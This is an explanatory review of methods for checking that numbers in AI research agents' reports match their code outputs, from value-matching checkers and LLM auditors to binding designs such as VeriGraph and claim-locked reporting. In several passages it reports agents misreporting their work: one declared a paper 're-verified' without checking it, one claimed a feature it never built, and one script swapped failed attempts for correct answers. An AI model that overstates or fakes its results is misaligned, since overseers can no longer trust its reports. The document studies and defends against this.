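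Comparing labels misses some mismatches. Suppose the clinic's log contains one line from before the age filter was corrected, "mean wait 37.6 minutes", and one from after, "mean wait 36.9 minutes". Both lines have the same label, so the checker could accept the outdated figure. The checker also doesn't interpret verbs, so if a file stores a difference as 0.44, it will match both "rose by 0.44" and "fell by 0.44".

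### How far to trust a certified number

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, the annotators had labelled 78 as traceable. That is a precision of 92%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 97%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before they labelled anything, so they couldn't have tuned them to fit the labels. The label score and the decoy test protect against different errors:

| Rule | Numbers accepted, of 211 | Traceable among them | Deliberately wrong values accepted |
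|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 (76%) | 88% |
| Label score only | 103 | 95 (92%) | 18.9% |
| Decoy test only | 120 | 104 (87%) | 3.8% |
| Both | 85 | 78 (92%) | 1.3% |

Most of the protection against misattribution comes from the label score. The decoy test does not improve precision on the labelled numbers, but it would matter if an agent made up a value that happened to fall near a plausible label.

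The checker's drawback is its low recall (the share of traceable numbers it certifies), which was about a third on the papers kept separate for testing. The annotators judged that 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers from those papers were traceable, or 57% after weighting. At these rates, the checker would certify about 34 of the numbers in a paper with 147. About 64 of the other 113 would be traceable, so someone who treated all 113 as errors would be wrong about most of them.

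Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry, but the label score was just too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. In six, the right entry was in a dense grid of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher than the right one.

They also tried replacing shared words with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. At a similar precision, that version certified 21 numbers, compared with 57 for the original. A label such as "rel_l2_std" has little meaning as a sentence, and its last three letters distinguish a standard deviation from a mean.

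### Language models as checkers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5, with a written guide and the three entries that best matched each number. The comparison below covers the 129 labelled numbers they hadn't used for tuning, and 94 of those 129 were traceable.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable among them | Share of traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
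| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Both accept | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

The language model and the checker have the same precision here, but the model accepts far more numbers, so it also accepts more wrong ones. Of the 53 unsupported numbers in the labelled samples, the model accepted 19 and the checker accepted 7. The model rejected all six numbers that had no source. The 19 it accepted were all misattributed; they were real values that belonged to something else, which the model failed to recognise.

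When the checker and the language model both accepted a number, they were right 51 times out of 52, compared with 40 out of 50 when only the language model accepted it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the remaining numbers for a person to review. The checker's software had also helped the language model by searching thousands of entries for the three best candidates.

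A language model needs the execution record to do this kind of work. When Luo and colleagues had one look for hidden flaws in research agents' work from the paper alone, it did little better than chance. With the logs and code, it did much better. The auditor in *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, reads the saved evidence and treats the agent's final report as a set of unverified claims. Its verdicts on whether an agent had succeeded matched those of human graders with an F1 of 0.82. F1 combines precision P and recall R,

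F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

A report still needs to be checked against the outputs even if the agent says it has already done so. In one benchmark session from *Into the Unknown*, an agent declared its paper "finished and manually re-verified". Its last command before that message had only listed the report and log files, which shows that the files exist but not that their numbers match the paper. *Into the Unknown* labels the message "lenient self-verification".

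*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well language models find errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, and by July 2026 the best model found 99%. The 99% is for papers with one error each, and models found a smaller share when a paper had several. The models' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show when a person could skip the review. The benchmark covers many kinds of research error, so the 99% may not apply to numbers that disagree with the code's output.

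### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check whole reports, including claims that contain no numbers. It gives GPT-6 Astra the report and the record of the work behind it. The model lists the claims it can check, compares them with the record, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with an excerpt and a reason.

The model's instructions draw on the researchers' four categories of false claim, including overstated success. For a claim that a task is complete, for example, the model checks which parts of the task the record covers. It doesn't receive anything the user said after the report.

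In the baseline, the same model received the same report and record, but only a short question about whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.9% | 67.9% |
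| F1 for faithful claims | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| Average of the two F1 scores | 93.1% | 80.4% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The code used a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the baseline found nothing clearly wrong.

FaithDetector can also be too strict. In another report, an agent said that installing a project's packages had generated a file called package-lock.json. The record showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the installation had succeeded. Installation normally creates this file, so the annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't confirmed afterwards that the file was there.

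The scores may be somewhat too high, since the labels come from the same study as the detector, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with it. Using GPT-6 Astra for both methods makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how well the instructions would work with another model. The baseline lacked both the four categories and a fixed answer format, so the test can't show whether the categories made the difference. The reports were also about programming, where wrong quantities are a small share of false claims.

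Precision would also fall if false claims were rarer. FaithDetector flagged about 2.2% of the faithful claims in the test. If 2% of 1,000 claims were unfaithful, the same error rates would give about 17 correct alarms and 22 false ones. A person would still have to read the evidence behind each of these 39 alarms, but that is much less work than checking all 1,000 claims.

### Running the code again

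Another way to check a number is to recompute it. *ScientistOne* (2026), which introduces a research agent of that name, includes an audit that recomputes the main score in each paper. One paper by The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39, which came from an ablation, but the solution the agent had selected scored 22.79. The wrong score would have passed value matching because it was in the agent's files. Of the 12 papers by The AI Scientist v2 that the audit could score, only 5 passed.

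Some checks use new code instead of rerunning the agent's. In *MM-ReportBench* (2026), a test of reports based on tables, three models each write a database query for every numerical claim, and the claim passes if at least two of them agree within 1%. This works without an execution record, but it checks claims against the data rather than the script's output, so a faithful report of a faulty script would fail. The tolerance is also fairly loose, so a group mean of 4.62 could be reported as 4.60 and still pass.

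Reruns often fail for practical reasons. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built ReAgent, a system that reads an agent's code, reruns the experiments and compares the results with the report. They started with 188 projects by research agents and had to exclude 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was missing. Of the other 96, only 33 reproduced their reported results.

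A failed rerun doesn't prove that the report was wrong. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent's rerun produced 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the process. It labelled the result "blocked" rather than "mismatched". Overall, ReAgent's verdicts on the code and the rerun were both correct for 70.8% of the projects, compared with 35.4% for Codex, a general programming agent running on the same model.

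### Checking a report by hand

A person with a report and its notebook can do the most useful checks without special software:

1. Copy the code and the original data into an empty folder, without any saved results. Restart the kernel and run every cell from top to bottom. If a cell stops because a variable or file is missing, the original results may have depended on something left over from an earlier run.
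2. Compare the new output with the saved output. In the clinic example, the mean wait would change from 37.6 to 36.9 minutes. If the code makes random choices, run it twice to find out how much the results vary on their own.
3. For each headline number, write down the cell or file it came from, the label beside it and the full value. Check that the group, statistic and run are the ones the sentence names. If no output has the number, look for a calculation that gives it, and otherwise mark it as unresolved.
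4. Read the sentence again for its direction, units and verdict words. For a difference, check which group the code subtracted from which. For "significant", find the p-value and the threshold.
5. Do the same for some numbers picked at random from the rest of the report, since an agent may take more care with its headline results.

Suppose a report on the two-group experiment says, "The treatment significantly improved scores, lowering them by 0.44 points (9.5%) across 240 participants." A check against the final output would give this:

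| Words in the report | Relevant output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "0.44 points" | difference (treated - control): -0.44 | Correct |
| "lowering" | The minus sign, with the treated group first | Correct |
| "9.5%" | 0.44 / 4.62, from two printed values | Correct |
| "240 participants" | n=120 and n=118 | Wrong, the total is 238 |
| "significantly" | p = 0.065 | Not supported at the usual threshold of 0.05 |
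| "improved" | None | Depends on whether a low score is good |

The claim-to-evidence checker would find none of these three problems, because it skips whole numbers and doesn't check verdict words.

A random sample gives only a rough idea of the whole report. If 20 randomly chosen numbers are all right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, because at that rate a sample of 20 would have a 5% chance of containing no errors. Yang and colleagues recommend making such checks routine rather than waiting until something seems wrong, and spending the most time on claims that affect a decision. For a report that will determine whether a clinic hires more staff, that probably means checking every waiting time in the summary and only a few numbers in the appendix.

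### Matching numbers from a faulty analysis

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested what happens when all the files agree on a wrong number. It used 74 working scientific programs, each with a log, a results file and a short report that named the source of every number. Dong then made a faulty copy of each set. The report, results file and log no longer agreed in 49 of the copies, and all three contained the same wrong value in the other 25.

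An automatic check of each number against its named source caught all 49 inconsistent sets and none of the 25 consistent ones. A language model caught 23 of the 25 consistent sets, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated that a result should be 1, but the report gave 1,000. It also flagged 12 of the 74 unaltered sets. Eight of those flags identified real flaws in how Dong had built the sets, and four were mistaken.

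Rerunning the code can expose a false log, but it can't show that the code does what the report describes. Shen and colleagues reproduced the reported results in 33 projects, but in eight of them the code had a problem, such as a method that differed from the one in the report. ReAgent found seven of these eight by reading the code.

A report can describe its code accurately and still rest on the wrong definition. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) describes a business-reporting system that reruns the query behind each figure and withholds any figure that doesn't match, but notes that this "guards arithmetic faithfulness, not definitional correctness". If the query for "active customers" counts everyone who has ever placed an order, rerunning it will return the same inflated number.

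None of these comparisons can show that an analysis used suitable data, a sensible method or the right definition. In the study of retinal patients, for example, rerunning the code from scratch would wrongly exclude the same 184 eyes. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the code's filter with the study's rule for which eyes to include.

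## Can a report be produced so that its numbers always match the outputs?

Software can guarantee that the digits in a report match the ones the code computed. The model writes a reference to a stored value, and a program replaces the reference with the digits. Tying a number to its stored value this way is called binding.

Binding prevents copying errors, but the agents in the NumTrace test made few of those. More often, they copied a number correctly but attached it to the wrong thing. Binding doesn't prevent this mistake, because a model can still pick the wrong reference.

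### Documents that compute their own numbers

The simplest form of binding is much older than analysis agents. R Markdown and Quarto are tools for writing documents that contain code. In Quarto, a sentence about the two-group experiment could look like this:

```
Treated participants scored `{python} f"{abs(diff):.2f}"` points lower
than controls (p = `{python} f"{p:.3f}"`).
```

When someone builds the document, Quarto runs the analysis, evaluates the two expressions and puts the results into the text: "Treated participants scored 0.44 points lower than controls (p = 0.065)."

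LaTeX, a typesetting system common in science, can do the same with macros. The analysis script writes a file that defines a command such as `\scorediff` as 0.44, and the author types the command instead of the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that research agents use macros like this in their papers. An agent can also type the digits into the definition itself, so the macro helps only if a script writes the definition.

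Each inserted value is guaranteed to equal the result of the named expression at build time, apart from rounding. A full rebuild also updates most stale results. For example, once the script removes the duplicate rows, the next full build changes 0.61 to 0.44 in every sentence that uses `diff`.

But the words around the number stay the same. If a corrected data file gave a difference of +0.10, the sentence above would read "0.10 points lower", because `abs` drops the sign and "lower" is ordinary text. The code can choose the words too:

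```
direction = "lower" if diff < 0 else "higher"
verdict = "significant" if p < 0.05 else "not significant"
```

Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, built a tool that replaces phrases in existing articles with code that computes them, so that the text matches the output. One language-model agent looks for phrases that code could compute, such as "better than" or "growing". A second agent writes an expression for a phrase, and software runs it and compares the result with the original wording. If they differ, the agent tries again. If the difference persists, the author's claim may be wrong. The author approves each replacement, and readers can then point at a phrase to highlight the data behind it.

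In the main example, "does not further improve" changes to "further improves" if the results change. However, "significantly" is fixed text before a computed "better" in the same passage, so even a tiny difference would be reported as "significantly better".

An expression can also produce the right text for the wrong reason. For example, a model could write code that gets the control group's mean, "4.62", by taking the larger of the two group means, which would give the wrong number if the treated group scored higher. Piscitelli and colleagues also tested their expressions on altered data, and found that GPT-4o often wrote expressions that gave the same results as their reference solutions.

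Other systems had already applied binding to text written by language models. In 2024, the research agent data-to-paper linked the numbers in its manuscripts to the output they came from, and SymGen had a model mix references to the underlying data into its sentences. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) notes that references like SymGen's make checking easier but don't rule out made-up numbers in a valid format.

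### VeriGraph: claims with a recorded origin

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, trained a small model to state its findings through function calls in its code. For the two-group experiment, its code might look like this:

```
c1 = bind("Treated minus control: {d:.2f} points", d=diff)
c2 = bind("The p-value is {p:.3f}", p=p_value)
c3 = infer(premises=[c1, c2],
           conclusion="Treatment significantly lowered the score.",
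           reasoning="The difference is negative and p is small.")
submit_answer(c3)
```

`bind()` turns stored values into a claim. The model writes a sentence with placeholders and names a variable for each one. The software inserts the values and saves them with the claim, along with the variable names. It rejects any sentence without a placeholder.

`infer()` draws a conclusion from earlier claims. The software checks that the premises are existing claims and that the model gave a conclusion and a reason, but not whether the conclusion follows. It would accept the third claim above even though p is 0.065. A judge model scored such steps during training, but the finished system answers questions without one.

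The claims form a graph that leads from the data through computed variables and bound claims to the conclusions. Each claim can depend only on earlier ones, so the graph has no loops. In one published example, the system had to choose which of three warehouses to restock first. Warehouse A had 120 items and used 30 a day, so it would run out in 4 days, but a delivery would take 6. The system bound the 4-day supply, the 2-day shortfall and a comparison of the warehouses' risk scores as separate claims. It inferred from these that A should be restocked first, and a reader who doubts that answer can check each step.

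The exact guarantee is that every final claim has a recorded path back to variables in the interpreter. Jin and colleagues say explicitly that `bind()` doesn't establish that the description of a value is true. Several kinds of error can therefore get through:

- **Typed numbers beside bound ones.** The software requires only one placeholder per sentence. The instructions forbid typing in numbers, but a model could still add an invented confidence interval to a sentence with one bound value.
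- **Retyped numbers in conclusions.** A conclusion can't contain placeholders, so the model has to copy any numbers in it. In a case study on card payments, one conclusion repeated three percentages from earlier claims.
- **The final report.** When the answer is a single claim, the user receives that claim. For a longer report, a language model receives the final claims and an instruction to write the report using only those. It types the numbers again, which brings back the original problem.
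- **Wrong units.** The payments case study also includes the claim that fee rates ranged from 10% to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. Nobody would accept card payments at those rates. The stored values are probably in hundredths of a percent, and the model presumably added the percent sign when it wrote the sentence.

To measure how well answers were supported, Jin and colleagues had a language model split each answer into single claims. Another model call judged whether the best-matching evidence from the system's own record supported each claim. The grounding rate is the share of claims with enough support.

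| System | Overall score on four benchmarks | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph, built on Qwen3-8B | 73.7 | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with Python | 73.2 | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with Python | 72.0 | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with Python | 62.4 | 59.5% |

About one in eight claims in VeriGraph's answers still lacked sufficient support in its own graph. The comparison with other systems probably favours VeriGraph, because its answers were checked against its own claims, which have similar wording, while the other systems' answers were checked against long logs of reasoning, code and output. Jin and colleagues report a gain in grounding rate of 14.04 points over Claude Opus 4.5, the baseline with the best overall score. The gain over GPT-5.4, the baseline with the best grounding rate, was 9.1 points.

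A system can also have a high grounding rate but give useless answers. A version of VeriGraph that was never trained on complete analyses had a grounding rate of 95.0%, but it scored 6.2 on TableBench, a test of questions about tables, compared with 73.6 for the version that was.

Binding seems to have reduced the quality of the writing very little. On open-ended research reports, VeriGraph scored 3.31 out of 5 for content and 3.56 for format, almost the same as Qwen3-8B with Python and no graph, which scored 3.39 and 3.41. The large models that answered without any tools scored well above 4. Jin and colleagues attribute this gap to VeriGraph assembling its text from the graph, but the similar Qwen3-8B scores make model size a likelier explanation.

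The bigger drawback is training, which took about 480 GPU-hours (4 GPUs for 24 hours, then 8 for 48 hours). A model that was only instructed to build the graph improved its grounding but did worse than the trained one.

### Claim-locked reporting: findings fixed before writing

In the tests by Fan and colleagues, claim-locked reporting was the only set-up that never reversed a result's direction. It removes most of the decisions that a model normally makes when it writes a report. The system starts from a structured record of finished results and works as follows:

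1. The claim builder, a program, turns the record into a list of claims called the ledger. Each claim has a source, its numbers, a direction where relevant, and a limit on how strongly the report may state it. The builder creates a claim only if it can find the source in the record.
2. A second program checks each claim against a fixed list of risks, such as a result that disappears after an adjustment.
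3. A third program applies the consequences. It can lower the permitted strength of a claim or exclude the claim, but it can't raise the strength.
4. A fourth program prints the numbers, tables and directions from the ledger.
5. The language model writes short connecting paragraphs within these limits.

For the two-group experiment, a ledger entry might contain:

```
source:            group comparison, final run
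numbers:           difference -0.44, p 0.065
direction:         lower in the treated group
allowed strength:  cautious
forbidden words:   "significant", "proves"
```

The ledger can also group numbers that would mislead on their own. For the brain-imaging data, the builder put the 10,041 differing connections and the 8 that remained after adjustment for body mass index into a single claim, so the software couldn't print the first count without the second.

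Fan and colleagues compared this system with the template from the same tests, in which the model still picks the findings and values. They measured how far the numbers in a report stayed the same when the system wrote it again from the same record. If A and B are the sets of numbers in two reports, their overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose one report on the two-group experiment gives 4.62, 4.18, −0.44 and 0.065, and another gives −0.44, 0.065 and 120. Together they contain five different numbers and share two of them, so J is 40% even though every number is correct.

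| Set-up | Overlap between runs | Strong statements without a hedge, per report |
|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3% | 2.95 |
| Template | 61.1% | 2.25 |
| Software picks the claims, the model writes the numbers | 85.0% | 1.60 |
| Software also prints the numbers | 98.0% | 1.40 |
| Full system, with limits on strength | 98.5% | 0.75 |

The template reached only 61.1% because the model chose different findings each time, even though the template printed them exactly. Letting software pick the claims helped more than letting it print the numbers, even though the model typed the digits itself in the third set-up.

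These figures are imprecise because they come from 20 brain-imaging reports for each set-up. The gain of 37.4 points over the template has a 95% interval from 15.1 to 59.7. On 800 short clinical-trial reports per set-up, the overlap rose from 79.5% with the template to 100%.

Overlap measures consistency, so a system that printed the same wrong number every time would score 100%. The evidence on accuracy is separate. In the 800 clinical-trial reports from the full system, the researchers found no statistical results that were missing from the record, compared with 20 for the template. They also found no reversed directions, but that finding is based on 116 reports, so the true rate could be up to about 2.5%. The software also copied each direction into the ledger from a label already in the record, whereas an analysis agent's code would have to produce that label first.

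The guarantee covers what the software prints, so the number and the direction match the ledger, and the ledger matches the record. It doesn't cover the connecting paragraphs. Four reviewers who didn't know which system had written each text counted 0.53 unsupported statements per brain-imaging report, compared with 1.65 for free writing and 2.33 for the template. If the record is wrong, the report will repeat the error consistently.

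In the researchers' comparison, locking made reports faster to produce because the model had less to write. A brain-imaging report took 77 seconds and about 4,200 output tokens, compared with 112 seconds and 5,400 for free writing. But for each field, someone first has to define the types of claim, the names that may appear and the risks to check. A report also can't include a finding that fits none of the defined types, which is a serious limit for exploratory analysis. The clinical-trial test left out trials with no significant difference, which would have needed another type of direction. The study didn't measure how well the reports read.

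### Proof-Carrying Numbers: marks for verified values

Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, proposed checking numbers at the moment of display. In his design, the model may write any number it likes, but the screen shows which ones have passed a check:

1. A data source returns each value with an identifier, along with what it measures, for whom and when.
2. The model writes the number inside a tag that contains the identifier.
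3. A program looks up the identifier and compares the written number with the stored value.
4. The display marks the number as verified if they match and adds a warning if they don't. A number without a tag gets no mark.

In the published example, a user asks how much the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The source returns 5.69201612823412 and the model writes 5.69%. The rule here requires an exact match, so the display adds a warning. Other rules allow rounding, abbreviations such as "K" for thousand, or approximate values if the text includes a word such as "about".

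Let t be a number in the text, C the set of stored claims, and Π the rule in force. The guarantee is that if the display marks t as verified, then

there is a claim c in C with R(t, c; Π) = 1,

where R is 1 if the number matches the claim under that rule. The display computes the mark itself, so a model can't fake one by writing a tick or the word "verified".

The check compares only the values, not the sentences around them. If a model writes "treated participants averaged 4.62" and tags the number with the control mean's identifier, the number gets a verified mark. That may be worse than no mark, because it gives the reader a reason to trust a false sentence. Solatorio acknowledges that users may think the marks guarantee more than the number.

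The rounding rule can also miss a mismatch. It rounds both the written and the stored value to d decimal places and compares the results. With d = 1, a written −0.36 matches a stored −0.44, because both round to −0.4. Setting d to the number of decimals in the written value would prevent this.

Signs cause the opposite problem. If the stored difference is −0.44, the correct phrase "0.44 points lower" would get a warning. The code could also store the difference without the minus sign, but then the incorrect phrase "0.44 points higher" would pass too.

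Coverage depends on how reliably the model adds tags. Solatorio says early experiments gave reasonable results but reports no figures. The design doesn't yet cover derived values, so the "9.5% fall" would appear without a mark even though it is correct. The check is fast because it needs only one lookup per number.

### The ledger of 1.92 million numbers

The largest use so far of links between numbers and outputs is in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad and colleagues that Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. In the study, 35 laboratories let 936 research agents work for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the files behind them.

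Agents also audited the work by recomputing headline findings from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. However, headline findings may be more accurate than the rest, and Maier does not give the number of claims tested or an error rate for the links.

Linking a reported number to a file is weaker than linking it to a specific value in that file. If a file holds the fidelity of both the baseline and the proposed method, the link is the same whichever one the agent reports. For each file, the research assistant in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) records the step that produced it and a fingerprint that changes if the file does. This record can reveal that a file is out of date, but not that a sentence uses the wrong row. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) describes a notebook that records the origin of individual values.

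No ledger of numbers would catch the errors that Maier describes. An agent that edited a journal of other agents' work read the code of three submissions and found that the claims in each did not match the code. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer, so the reported success rate would have matched the output file exactly. Another agent then checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

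The agents also drew conclusions that their numbers didn't support. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of significance as proof of no effect. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in performance.

### Five false sentences under each design

The table uses the false sentences about the two-group experiment to show how the designs differ. It assumes that the model makes the same mistake each time and that the software works as described. It leaves out the ledger of 1.92 million numbers because Maier doesn't describe its links in enough detail.

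| Mistake | Computed document | VeriGraph | Claim-locked reporting | Proof-Carrying Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two means are swapped | Gets through if the model names the wrong variables | Gets through in the same way | Stopped if the ledger is right | Gets through, with both means marked as verified |
| "Raised the score by 0.44" | Gets through unless code picks the verb | Gets through | Stopped in the text that software prints | Gets a warning, but so does "lowered the score by 0.44" |
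| The outdated 0.61 | Stopped by a full rebuild | Gets through if the model uses a claim from before the fix | Stopped if the record holds only the final run | Gets through if the old value still has an identifier |
| "A significant fall" | Gets through unless code picks the word | Gets through | Stopped if a rule covers it | Gets through |
| An invented confidence interval | Gets through if the model types it | Gets through beside a bound value | Possible only in the connecting text | Appears without a mark |
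| A correct report of faulty code | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |

VeriGraph can accept the outdated figure because `bind()` saves a value when the model creates the claim, and the claim stays in the graph after the data change. A rebuilt document does not keep values from earlier versions.

The invented interval would be easy to prevent in a computed document. A short script could search the text for digits outside an expression and block the build if it finds any. The script would need exceptions for years, section numbers and chosen settings such as a threshold of 0.05. The model could still assign the invented values to variables, but then they would be visible in the code as typed-in numbers.
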